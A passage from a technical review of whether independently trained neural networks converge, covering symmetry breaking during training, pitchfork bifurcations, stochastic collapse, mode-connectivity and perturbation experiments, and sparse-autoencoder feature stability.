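The remaining reply is that the networks are tiny. Exclusive-or has only four input combinations, which places few constraints on what a neuron might be doing. Networks that learned several logic gates at once did have fewer explanations, although the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates. Huh and colleagues' argument about multiple tasks also supports this reply, though it concerns the number of good representations, not the number of explanations for one network. Méloux and colleagues answer that anyone who expects the problem to disappear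 in large models has to show why. Their counts don't establish how common the problem is in large models, but they are a good reason to include the control.

### Where the views make different predictions

Retraining can settle many questions, but not whether a shared representation represents reality or whether a useful explanation has to be unique. The table gives the results that would favour each view. In the row on algorithms, universality is strong if the same algorithm recurs and weak if the algorithms only belong to the same family.

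| Question | Convergence predicts | Path dependence predicts | Levels of description predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two runs coincide once matching has removed the symmetries? | Yes, and more closely in larger models | Runs form groups, and matching fails between groups | Broad structure coincides, individual weights don't |
| When does a run's outcome become fixed? | Runs that differ midway still finish alike | Early differences between runs predict the final ones | Abilities appear at similar times, in different places |
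| Do small networks learn the same algorithm? | Yes, if the task is demanding enough (strong universality) | Several algorithms appear, and early events choose between them | The algorithms share a family and differ in detail (weak universality) |
| Do features and attention heads recur? | Yes, after a change of coordinates | Some runs lack features or heads that others have | The same jobs recur, but not the exact directions or positions |
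| Do equally good runs behave alike on unfamiliar inputs? | Yes, increasingly so with more data and tasks | Groups of runs generalise in different ways | Average scores are similar, individual answers vary |
| Do safety findings survive retraining? | A probe or steering vector works after a rotation | A finding can be true of one run and false of the next | The method works again, but researchers must refit the tool |

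## How training leaves a symmetric state and takes a branch

Whether retrained networks end up alike depends partly on how each run leaves its starting state. Training usually begins with small random weights, so a new network is close to a symmetric state in which all neurons are zero and therefore identical. A network with only two weights can show how training leaves this state and what determines the direction it takes.

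### A network with two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and its task is to multiply the input by a positive number $s$. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2.$$

Any weights with $ab = s$ solve the task. Flipping the signs of both weights doesn't change their product, so it doesn't change the network's output. The flip changes every state except $a = b = 0$.

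Gradient descent with very small steps follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (s-ab)\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = (s-ab)\,a.$$

Both rates are zero at the origin, so a run that started exactly there would never leave, although the network would be useless. The origin is a saddle, a point where the loss is momentarily flat but rises in some directions and falls in others. Close to it, $ab$ is negligible, and adding and subtracting the equations gives

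$$\frac{d(a+b)}{dt} \approx s\,(a+b), \qquad \frac{d(a-b)}{dt} \approx -s\,(a-b).$$

The sum grows exponentially at rate $s$, while the difference decays at the same rate. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) shows that these two directions follow from symmetry alone, and that they also describe the curvature of the loss at the origin for each neuron in a tanh network of any width.

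Further from the origin, the sum changes at rate $(s-ab)(a+b)$, so it never changes sign. If a run starts with a nonzero sum, both weights end with the sign of that sum. The table shows three runs with $s = 1$.

| Start $(a, b)$ | Starting sum | End $(a, b)$ | Product at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, −0.01) | 0.01 | (1.0001, 0.9999) | 1 |
| (0.01, −0.02) | −0.01 | (−0.9999, −1.0001) | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | (1.82, 0.55) | 1 |

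The two runs with small starts take opposite branches but compute the same function throughout training. Their products both start at −0.0002 and stay equal, because swapping the weights and flipping their signs turns one run into the other.

The run from (2, −1) ends with unequal weights because gradient descent with very small steps never changes $a^2 - b^2$. *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models* (Arjevani and Field, 2019) derives this from the rescaling symmetry and shows that a similar quantity stays constant in ReLU networks. The starting weights therefore determine which branch the run reaches and where on it the run ends, and neither affects what the network computes.

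A run that starts close to the origin leaves it slowly. With a starting sum of 0.01, the weights take about 5 units of time to become large. Making the starting sum 100 times smaller adds only 4.6 units, because the growth is exponential. During this time the loss hardly changes, although the network has already begun to move towards one branch.

### The pitchfork and the share of seeds on each branch

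When the two weights are equal, each of them follows $da/dt = sa - a^3$. This is a special case of

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \mu a - a^3 + h,$$

where $a$ now stands for the distance from a symmetric state in one direction, $\mu$ determines whether that state is stable, and $h$ is a small bias from the data.

Suppose first that $h$ is zero. If $\mu$ is negative, the only resting state is $a = 0$, and every run returns to it. If $\mu$ is positive, $a = 0$ is unstable and there are two stable resting states, at $+\sqrt{\mu}$ and $-\sqrt{\mu}$. The change at $\mu = 0$ is called a pitchfork bifurcation. A bifurcation happens during training only if $\mu$ passes through zero, for instance because other weights or the learning rate have changed. If $\mu$ is fixed and positive, the run leaves an unstable state without a bifurcation.

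One equation can represent a network with many weights because usually only one direction loses stability at a time. The loss still curves upward in the other directions, so the remaining weights settle at values that depend on $a$. Alexander (2026), in *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, uses this argument, called Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction, to show which standard forms the behaviour can take. If the loss is the same for $a$ and $-a$, the result is a pitchfork. Otherwise, if the original resting state persists, the result is generally a transcritical bifurcation, in which that state and another cross and exchange stability. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, applies a pitchfork to the features of sparse autoencoders.

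Alexander's main example is a network with $m$ hidden neurons and $d$ inputs, whose activation function changes gradually from a straight line to tanh. When the activation is linear and the outgoing weights are fixed, the output depends on the incoming weights only through one weighted sum for each input. The loss is therefore flat in $(m-1)d$ of the $md$ directions, or 45 out of 50 for ten neurons and five inputs. Alexander proved this in the proof-checking language Lean.

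Alexander attributes the flat directions to excess weights rather than symmetry, because the directions remain when the neurons have unequal outgoing weights. This rules out permutation symmetry as the cause. But moving along a flat direction doesn't change the output on any input, so each such move is a parameter symmetry in the broad sense.

A penalty on large weights makes the flat directions curve upward, and this effect weakens as the activation changes from linear to tanh. In the example with ten neurons, whose outgoing weights all differ, the linear network's solution stops being a minimum when the activation is about 72% tanh. The change is nearly a pitchfork bifurcation because of the shape of tanh near zero, not because the neurons are interchangeable. The paper gives conflicting figures for how this point depends on width, so they are left out here. Alexander varies the shape of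 the activation function, so the example shows how the loss landscape differs between networks, not what happens during a training run.

If $h$ is not zero, it can override the start. While $a$ is small, $a^3$ is negligible and

$$a(t) + \frac{h}{\mu} = \left(a(0) + \frac{h}{\mu}\right)e^{\mu t},$$

so the sign of $a(0) + h/\mu$ determines the branch. Take $\mu = 0.1$, $h = 0.0002$ and $a(0) = -0.001$. The run starts on the negative side, but $h/\mu$ is 0.002, which makes the total positive. The run crosses zero and settles on the positive branch, near 0.32.

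Different seeds give different starting values. If these follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of seeds that take the positive branch is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{\mu\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the share in the example is $\Phi(2)$, or about 98%. The table gives the share for other values, again with $\mu = 0.1$. These numbers are an illustration and not measurements from trained networks.

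| Bias $h$ | Positive branch, $\sigma = 0.001$ | Positive branch, $\sigma = 0.004$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.00005 | 69% | 55% |
| 0.0001 | 84% | 60% |
| 0.0002 | 98% | 69% |

The negative branch still exists when few seeds take it. At $\mu = 0.1$, it disappears only once $h$ exceeds about 0.012, which is 60 times the bias in the example. If 98% of seeds take the positive branch, researchers who train 20 seeds have a 63% chance of seeing only that branch, and they might wrongly conclude that the task has a single solution.

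In the examples so far, a single threshold separates the starts that lead to each branch. Real networks may be harder to predict. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) argues that symmetry and chaotic training can together produce fractal boundaries, where starts that lead to different solutions are mixed together at every scale. If so, researchers could still count how many seeds reach each solution, but predicting the outcome of a particular seed would require knowing its start extremely precisely.

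### Exact and approximate symmetry

An exact parameter symmetry makes the loss the same on both sides, so $h$ is zero for any data. If the random initialization is also symmetric, the seeds divide evenly between the branches. The branches compute the same function with different weights, so relabelling removes the difference between the runs.

Unlike a parameter symmetry, a symmetry in the data can relate networks that compute different functions. Suppose that an object's shape and colour predict its label about equally well, and that a network tends to rely on whichever cue it learns faster early in training. A network that relies on shape and one that relies on colour may score alike, but they will disagree about an object with the shape of one class and the colour of another.

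In real data, one of two cues is usually slightly more useful or easier to learn, so $h$ is small but not zero, and the seed's influence is a matter of degree. Something similar may happen among the frequencies that small networks use for modular addition.

Physicists call it spontaneous symmetry breaking when the rules are symmetric but the outcome isn't, and explicit symmetry breaking when the rules favour one side. For a choice of this kind, the convergence view is that $h/(\mu\sigma)$ is usually large, and the path-dependence view is that it is often small. Both could be right about different features of the same network.

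### Plateaus with many neurons

Zhao and colleagues show in their work on invariant manifolds that two identical neurons in the same layer stay identical during training only if their outgoing weights match as well as their incoming ones. If only the incoming weights match, the neurons become different.

Suppose two neurons have equal outgoing weights and incoming weights $\bar{w} + \delta$ and $\bar{w} - \delta$. Swapping the neurons reverses the sign of $\delta$ without changing the loss, so the loss contains only even powers of $\delta$, as in a pitchfork with $h = 0$. If the loss curves downward at $\delta = 0$ in some direction of $\delta$, the neurons separate, and their small starting difference determines which neuron moves in which direction.

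For example, suppose a network of two ReLU neurons, with both outgoing weights fixed at 1, learns the target $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, where the inputs are independent standard normal variables. While the neurons are identical, their error is lowest when their shared weight vector points halfway between those of the target's neurons. This leaves a mean squared error of about 0.18, compared with 1.32 for a network that always outputs zero. To improve further, the neurons have to separate so that each can match one of the target's.

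With more neurons, the loss can stay level for a long time before this happens. David Saad and Sara Solla analysed such plateaus in 1995 for networks learning from a stream of fresh examples. At first, all the network's neurons learn much the same mixture of the target's neurons. The error barely changes until small differences between the network's neurons grow large enough for each to specialise.

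Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function, can pass through a series of plateaus. Andrew Saxe and colleagues worked out the two-layer case, which Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, take as their starting point. They split the target into independent patterns, called modes, with strengths $s_i$. Under simplifying assumptions about the inputs and the starting weights, the strength $\hat{s}_i$ that the network has learned for each mode follows

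$$\frac{d\hat{s}_i}{dt} = 2\hat{s}_i\,(s_i - \hat{s}_i).$$

Each mode stays near zero for roughly $\ln(s_i/\hat{s}_i(0))/(2s_i)$ units of time and then grows quickly. If two modes of strength 2 and 0.5 start at 0.0001, the network has half learned the stronger one at time 2.5 and the weaker one at time 8.5. In between, the loss is almost constant because the network is close to a saddle where it has fitted the strong mode but not yet started to fit the weak one. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning.

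The data mostly determines the order in which the network learns the modes, since a mode's starting value affects its learning time only logarithmically. But the seed can reverse the order of two modes with similar strengths. If a mode of strength 1 starts at $10^{-6}$ and one of strength 0.9 starts at $10^{-4}$, the network learns the weaker one first, at about time 5.1, and the stronger one at about 6.9. It eventually learns both, so in this case the difference between seeds is temporary.

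In *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026) show that adding noise to the data reverses this process, restoring the broken symmetries one after another in sharp transitions. They show this analytically for linear networks and numerically for deep linear ones.

### Poor solutions that keep most of the symmetry

Some training runs end at imperfect solutions. Arjevani and Field trained networks with 20 inputs and 20 ReLU neurons to copy the target $\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, in which each neuron responds to a single input. Renumbering the target's inputs and neurons in the same way leaves its weights unchanged.

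Arjevani and Field ran each experiment 100 times from random starts. Some runs stopped at poor minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss although better solutions exist elsewhere. All the solutions they found in the basic experiment kept a large part of the target's symmetry, which they call the principle of least symmetry breaking. In one pattern, 19 neurons follow the same rule and the twentieth follows its own, so five numbers specify all 400 weights.

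*Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2021) describes these solutions for a general number of inputs $d$. In the best kind of poor minimum, all but one of the neurons point almost exactly in the right direction, and the last points backwards, computing roughly $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j)$ instead of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j)$.

The difference between these two functions is $x_j$, and the other neurons can supply most of it. Each gives $x_j$ a weight of about $2/d$, and since about half of them are active at any time, their contributions add up to about $x_j$. The remaining loss is about $0.30/d$ for one backward neuron, twice that for two, and three times that for three. This helps explain why gradient descent can get stuck, since the other neurons have already compensated for most of the error.

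Swapping the backward neuron with another neuron relabels the network without changing the function it computes. But a network that fails on $x_3$ computes a different function from one that fails on $x_7$, and their losses are equal only because the inputs are interchangeable in the data. With 20 inputs, one backward neuron gives 20 such functions and two give 190. Different random seeds can therefore produce networks that have the same loss and the same kind of structure but compute different functions.

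Arjevani and Field had no proof that poor minima must be so symmetric, and they found exceptions. When they shifted the inputs to make them all positive, the symmetry disappeared. In networks with four to six layers, the symmetry was visible only in the lower layers. But when they gave half of the target's neurons larger weights, the solutions kept much of the target's remaining symmetry, as the principle predicts.

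These minima appear and disappear through bifurcations. If $d$ varies continuously, the solutions with one backward neuron change from saddles to minima at about $d = 5.71$. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2022) shows that extra neurons can reverse this change. With one extra neuron, minima of this kind occur only when the network has at least eight inputs, and with two they disappear.

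The result still holds when small changes to the target break its symmetry. It is one reason to expect wider networks to give more consistent results across seeds, because a run has fewer poor minima to stop in. However, the proof covers only adding a few neurons to a very simple network, and removing less symmetric minima takes more neurons.

### Weight decay and noise can hold a network in place

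Training doesn't always leave a symmetric state. Weight decay, for instance, adds a penalty $\gamma(a^2+b^2)/2$ to the loss of the two-weight network. When the weights are equal, they then follow

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (s - \gamma)\,a - a^3,$$

which is the pitchfork equation with $\mu = s - \gamma$. If $\gamma$ is less than $s$, both branches survive and the network learns the product $s - \gamma$. If $\gamma$ is greater than $s$, the network ends at zero whatever the seed.

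Ziyin proves a general version of this for any reflection symmetry, including the exchange of two neurons. In that case, the two neurons are identical at the point halfway between a network and its mirror image, and the sum of squared weights is smaller there. Strong enough weight decay therefore gives that point a lower total loss, even if it fits the data less well. The identical neurons need not be zero. For example, with the loss $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$, any amount of weight decay makes the two weights equal, and weak decay leaves them just under one half.

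In an experiment with ResNet-18, an image network, Ziyin found that weight decay led neurons in a late layer to form groups with nearly the same activity. Such groups were rare without weight decay. When many neurons are copies of one another, matching neurons between two training runs is ambiguous, because a neuron in one network may match several in the other equally well.

Noise can have the same effect as weight decay. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step is partly random. But identical neurons receive the same update on every batch, so the noise never separates them. If the neurons differ slightly, the noise acting on that difference is roughly proportional to its size.

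Proportional noise pulls a quantity towards zero. If a number is alternately multiplied by 1.5 and 0.5, the average factor is 1, but every pair of steps leaves only 75% of it. Chen and colleagues add noise of this kind to the pitchfork:

$$da = (\mu a - a^3)\,dt + \zeta a\,dB,$$

where $dB$ is a random step and $\zeta$ is the strength of the noise. While $a$ is small, its logarithm drifts at rate $\mu - \zeta^2/2$. If $\zeta^2 \geq 2\mu$, the network collapses to the symmetric state even though that state is a local maximum of the loss. With $\mu = 0.1$, this takes a noise strength of about 0.45. Chen and colleagues call the process stochastic collapse.

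Ziyin derives a matching condition for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If the curvature of the loss averages −0.1 across batches and the squared curvature averages 1, the symmetric state becomes attractive at a learning rate of about 0.2. Chen and colleagues' equation gives the same threshold for these values.

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in practice by training VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on small photographs. Several layers had large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights, and higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons. Smaller batches make the gradient noisier, so they should have had a similar effect, but the results for batch size were more complicated. The theory is better at explaining why clusters form than at predicting how many there will be.

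Stochastic collapse also suggests that a run can take a branch late in training. In the linear networks, noise holds the weakest modes at zero, and lowering the learning rate releases some of them. In the pitchfork equation with this noise and no bias, $a$ never crosses zero, so a run released this way still takes the branch that its starting sign selected. If the data add a bias, it keeps pushing $a$ towards the favoured branch while the influence of the start fades, so nearly every seed should take that branch on release. Researchers could test this by training at a high learning rate for different lengths of time, then lowering it and counting how many seeds take each branch.

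Finite steps can also erase differences along a continuous symmetry. In the two-weight network, a step with learning rate $\eta$ and error $e$ multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1 - \eta^2 e^2$. If the error on each batch keeps fluctuating, the weights slowly become equal in size and no longer reflect their initial imbalance. With a learning rate of 0.1 and errors of about 0.5, about 8% of the initial $a^2 - b^2$ would remain after 1,000 steps.

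*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) gives a general condition under which a training algorithm breaks a continuous symmetry in this way. Rescaling meets the condition when the gradients on the two weights differ in size, but a pure rotation does not. Noise could therefore balance the weights in networks trained from different seeds and still leave the networks' coordinates rotated relative to each other.

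### Symmetry breaking as a general account of learning

In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the much broader proposal that breaking and restoring parameter symmetries is the main factor determining the stages of training, the complexity of the learned function and how representations change from layer to layer.

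Evidence for the claim about stages comes from a small network that started with nearly identical neurons and was trained to copy another network. The loss fell rapidly at about the times when pairs of neurons moved apart, and was level in between. This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because if a task needs several different neurons, they have to separate as the network learns it, whatever causes the stages.

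They also removed the permutation symmetries from a ResNet-18. In the ordinary network, pictures of the same class produced almost identical activity in the last layers, a pattern called neural collapse. In the modified network, activity still varied within each class. This is better evidence that symmetry plays a causal role, though only for one phenomenon in one kind of network.

A deep linear network has infinitely many perfect solutions, and their internal representations can be very different. Ziyin and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent nevertheless reaches solutions in which every layer of one network matches every layer of another up to scale and rotation, even if the networks have different depths and received differently transformed inputs. Symmetry can therefore make retrains more alike as well as less alike, provided that noise determines which of the equivalent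 solutions training reaches. Ziyin and colleagues hope to extend the result to nonlinear networks but have no proof for them.

Ziyin and colleagues discuss several objections to their hypothesis. Symmetry may not be enough without weight decay or noise, some of the phenomena may occur without symmetry, and a more basic principle may lie behind it. The first objection seems the most serious, since the two-weight network has the same symmetry whether it ends at zero or on a branch. The symmetry determines which states are available, but predicting which one a run reaches also requires knowing the strength of the data, the weight decay and the noise.

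Parameter symmetries may also be too narrow a class to consider. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) studies the Hessian, the matrix that records how the loss curves around a trained network. The loss is almost flat in most directions and curves sharply in a few. The paper explains this pattern by treating the network as a slightly altered version of a highly symmetric one, in which many directions have exactly the same curvature. For a network that sorts points into 15 clusters, moving away from the symmetric network splits one group of 14 equal curvatures into 14 distinct large ones.

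The symmetries that produce this pattern generally don't come from permuting or rescaling the weights. Arjevani finds them by slightly changing the architecture or the data. Much of what trained networks have in common may therefore come from approximate symmetries of the whole learning problem, which a search for exact parameter symmetries would miss.

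## When a run's outcome becomes fixed

A network that has started along one branch may still end up on another. To find out how long this remains possible, researchers copy a partly trained network, train the copies separately and check whether they reach the same outcome. If they do, that outcome was already fixed when the copies were made.

### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, applied this test to image networks. They trained a parent network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own data order and its own random changes to the images. They then measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two finished sets of weights. If the error rose less than 2 percentage points above the average of the two ends, they counted the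 parent as stable. This measure works like the loss barrier, but uses the share of wrong answers instead of the loss.

When the copies shared only their starting weights, just one of the five networks was stable. For the other four, the error partway along the line was as high as for random guessing, although both ends were accurate. All four became stable later in training:

| Network | Images | Share of training completed when the parent became stable |
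|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Stable from the start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (larger photographs) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training every pair of copies for the full number of steps. The barriers were indistinguishable from before, so the result depended on the parent's state when it was copied. The ImageNet figures are less certain because they come from test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point they tried.

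Pruning also suggested that a run's outcome becomes fixed early. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to earlier values and trained it again. A ResNet-20 with about 17% of its weights was roughly 3 percentage points less accurate than the full network when those weights were reset to their starting values. Pruned networks could match the full network when reset to values from early in training instead, but only if they also passed the stability test.

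A low barrier shows that two networks lie in one connected region of low error, but they may still give different outputs for individual images. A high barrier doesn't prove that they compute different functions, since reordering one network's neurons can produce a barrier without changing the function it computes.

### Changing a single weight

Frankle and colleagues' copies received different noise all the way to the end, so the test can't show whether one early push would have been enough to separate them. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the noise and kept only the push:

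1. Choose starting weights, either random or from a pretrained model.
2. Train the network until time $t$.
3. Copy it, and change one copy's weights slightly.
4. Train both copies to the end on the same batches in the same order, with the same augmentation and with deterministic arithmetic.
5. Measure the gap between the finished networks.

They confirmed that without the change in step 3, the two networks finished identical. Their measures of the gap included the distance between the weights, the loss barrier and a version of CKA.

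For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing one of about a million weights at the start of training was enough to produce a loss barrier, even though the change was well below the rounding noise of ordinary GPUs. The same kinds of change had much less effect after 125 of the 25,000 training steps, when the learning rate was still rising to its full value. After the halfway point, only changes about 10% as large as the starting weights produced a barrier.

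The outcome therefore became fixed gradually, as the perturbation needed to change it kept growing. The point that Frankle and colleagues found for ResNet-20, 3% of the way through training, is when ordinary training noise became too weak to change the outcome. At the start, almost any perturbation separated the copies. Later, a perturbation along a training gradient had more effect than a random one of the same size.

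Reordering neurons to match the copies did not lower the barriers. This suggests that the copies had learned different functions, though a better matching method might lower the barriers.

The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where a small difference $\varepsilon$ typically grows like $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert e^{\lambda t}$. While that formula holds, a change 100 times smaller leaves a gap 100 times smaller at any given time. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance and the barrier did not grow exponentially over training, and that the curves for changes of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable. They leave the cause open. The exponential departure from a saddle in the two-weight network may describe the first steps of such a run, but not the whole run.

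Making ResNets wider and shallower and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start improved stability the most. Combining the two helped further but did not remove the barriers for changes made at the very start. Adam made training less stable than plain stochastic gradient descent. The paper gives contradictory results for batch size and weight decay. The main text reports that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, while an appendix reports the reverse for both, so neither finding is usable until someone repeats the comparison.

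### Fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model

Kwok and colleagues found that image networks retrained from a shared pretrained model stay close together, as one might expect. They pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, or the other way round. When they started from a late pretraining checkpoint, changes of up to 1% of the initial weight scale left barriers of 0.01 or less. Starting from a checkpoint 0.24% of the way through pretraining was more like training from scratch.

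Language models did not follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model that researchers usually adapt to classification tasks, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. The last checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. On one of these, QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The last checkpoint also gave the best QNLI accuracy, 91% against 84% for the first, so low stability did not mean that training had failed.

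Kwok and colleagues saw the same trend when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Checkpoints from later in its 3 trillion tokens of pretraining led to higher barriers. An image transformer with an extra round of training before fine-tuning had barriers about ten times those of the same model without it. They suggest that long pretraining may fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs.

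Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model therefore won't necessarily finish in one connected region. Anyone comparing them has to measure whether they do for the model and task in question.

### An instability that precedes visible change

Yang instead looks for commitment by watching a network's activations $z$ for the moment when distinct groups can first form. Yang attaches a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the activations as several round clouds of equal width. The mixture model learns each cloud's centre and a shared precision $\beta$, which is 1 divided by a cloud's variance in any direction. The network receives no gradient from this model, so its training is unaffected.

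Suppose that the mixture has just two clouds, and that both centres lie at the mean of the activations. The clouds are then interchangeable, like identical neurons. Move the centres a small distance $\varepsilon$ to either side of the mean, along a direction in which the activations have variance $\sigma^2$. If $z$ now stands for a point's position along that direction, measured from the mean, the mixture model's loss changes by

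$$\frac{\beta\varepsilon^2}{2} - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\cosh(\beta\varepsilon z)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{\beta\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\big(1-\beta\sigma^2\big).$$

The first term is the cost of moving the centres away from the average point. The second is the gain from giving each point a centre on its own side. The gain wins once $\beta\sigma^2$ exceeds 1, and this happens first in the direction of greatest variance. With more than two clouds the loss changes by a different amount, but the threshold is the same. The critical precision is therefore

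$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}(\mathrm{Cov}\,z)},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which equals that greatest variance.

For example, suppose the activations have variance 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, so $\beta_c$ is 0.25. At $\beta = 0.2$ the bracket is positive in both directions (0.2 and 0.8), and the centres stay together. At $\beta = 0.5$ the bracket is −1 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, so the centres separate along the first direction only. The change at $\beta_c$ is a pitchfork bifurcation. As a network trains, its activations usually spread out, which lowers $\beta_c$ until $\beta$ exceeds it.

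The covariance determines the axis along which the centres separate, but not which centre goes to which side. A small comparison of seeds in Yang's appendices illustrates this. With artificial data in two clusters, the centres separated along the data's main axis. With a single round cluster, which has no main axis, the direction varied at random from seed to seed and the separation was about 27 times smaller.

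The instability can come long before any visible change. Yang trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, with three seeds per setting. In the standard setting, $\beta$ passed $\beta_c$ at about step 37, and the networks memorised their training examples by about step 250. They began to do well on unseen examples (grokking) only at about step 8,900. With a tenth of the weight decay, grokking took about 147,000 steps. Yang thinks the delay occurs because a small departure from an unstable state grows slowly.

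However, the early crossing is little help in predicting a run's outcome. It came equally early in the runs without weight decay, none of which grokked within 50,000 steps. Its timing also depends partly on the mixture model, whose initial precision Yang deliberately set low. On the raw activations of Pythia-160M, the same initial precision was already above the critical value, so there was no crossing to observe.

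Weight decay raises a further difficulty because it holds a run at the symmetric state in the two-weight network but shortens the wait before grokking. Yang adds a separate term to the pitchfork equation to account for this, and says the measured relation between weight decay and waiting time is empirical, not a prediction of the theory. The plateau before grokking may therefore be a different kind of state from a layer of identical neurons.

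### Early signs of which features will be interpretable

Yang's most detailed evidence comes from sparse autoencoders with 2,048 features each, trained for 20,000 steps on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Yang scored a feature's purity by taking the 100 tokens that activated it most and finding the share that belonged to the most common part of speech among them. A feature that responds only to nouns scores 1, and one with no preference scores about 0.22, since nouns make up 21% of the text.

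The table shows how well purity at each stage predicted final purity, as a rank correlation across features.

| Training step | Share of training | Correlation with final purity |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| 261 | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 11% | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.88 |

The correlation began to rise at about the time Yang's measures showed the features separating. Features in the top tenth for purity at 5% of training finished with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for those in the bottom tenth. Yang calls this a feature lottery. Results were similar for rare and common tokens and for dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 features, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.41.

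Comparing with the chance level of 0.22 makes the early ranking look more informative than it is. Features picked without regard to early purity would score the average for all active features, which was 0.58 in the one seed for which Yang reports it. With a correlation of 0.41, the early ranking accounts for only about 17% of the variation in final ranks. Much of the order was settled between 5% and 50% of training, and Yang accepts that the lottery is not complete at 5%. Purity also doesn't record which part of speech a feature prefers, so a feature could switch from nouns to verbs and keep its score.

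These figures describe what happens within a run. Yang trained the autoencoder with three seeds and averaged the correlations, but did not match features across seeds, so each autoencoder's winners could be predictable even if the three had none in common. All three were also trained on activations from the same Pythia model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the language model were retrained.

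In an appendix, Yang paired the decoder directions of an untrained autoencoder with those of the finished one and found an average cosine of 0.895. A likely explanation is that the directions hardly moved during training. Yang partly credits the large number of directions to choose from, but the best match among 2,048 random directions in 768 dimensions should have a cosine of only about 0.12. The result supports the suspicion that McCann found high cosines between seeds because the autoencoders shared a starting dictionary. The tokens that activated each feature changed much more, with an average matched cosine of only 0.13 between the start and end of training. An autoencoder's decoder directions may therefore be largely fixed before training begins, while what its features respond to is settled later.

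### Outcomes that greater precision doesn't predict

An outcome may be fixed by the starting weights and still be impossible to predict from them in practice. Ly and Gong, in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, test this by starting pairs of runs whose weights differ by at most about $\varepsilon$, and counting the fraction of pairs $f(\varepsilon)$ that end differently. They fit the curve

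$$f(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\phi}.$$

If $\phi$ is 1, halving the uncertainty in the starting point halves the chance of a wrong prediction, but if $\phi$ is close to 0, it barely reduces that chance.

The smallest network has two tanh neurons and four weights, and is trained on eight data points at a learning rate of 2.7. Runs end with identical neurons, exactly opposite neurons, or weights that grow without limit. The fraction of pairs of nearby starting points that lead to different outcomes scales as the distance between them to the power 0.08, so halving that fraction would require setting the starting weights about 5,800 times more precisely.

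The mechanism depends on the large learning rate. At that rate, a run whose neurons are identical moves chaotically and never settles. Nearby runs are drawn towards the state of identical neurons on average, but that state contains scattered points that repel them, and a run that passes close to one can reach a different outcome. Chaotic motion brings runs near these points from starting points throughout the region, so starting points that lead away from the state are mixed at every scale with ones that lead to it. Ly and Gong call such a region riddled. The same network showed no riddling at a learning rate of 0.1.

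They then trained a 12-layer image network with only 12,036 weights on handwritten digits, half of them wrongly labelled. Here the outcome was the set of neurons that shrank to zero. The exponent was indistinguishable from zero over ten orders of magnitude. When they flipped the last binary digit of single weights, about 48% of pairs still ended with different sets. But pairs of finished networks disagreed on only about 2.9% of their predictions, so the unpredictability was mostly in which neurons survived.

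The largest disagreement was between copies of BERT. Ly and Gong took a model already fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, made pairs of slightly different copies and trained them further. At a learning rate close to the best one, the two copies in a pair disagreed on 27% of reviews, however small the initial difference. At a rate 500 times lower, which was too low to train the model well, they disagreed on 0.1%.

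Some of the 27% disagreement between copies may come from runs that trained badly. On a task with two answers, two models disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the copies must have been wrong on at least 13.5% of reviews on average.

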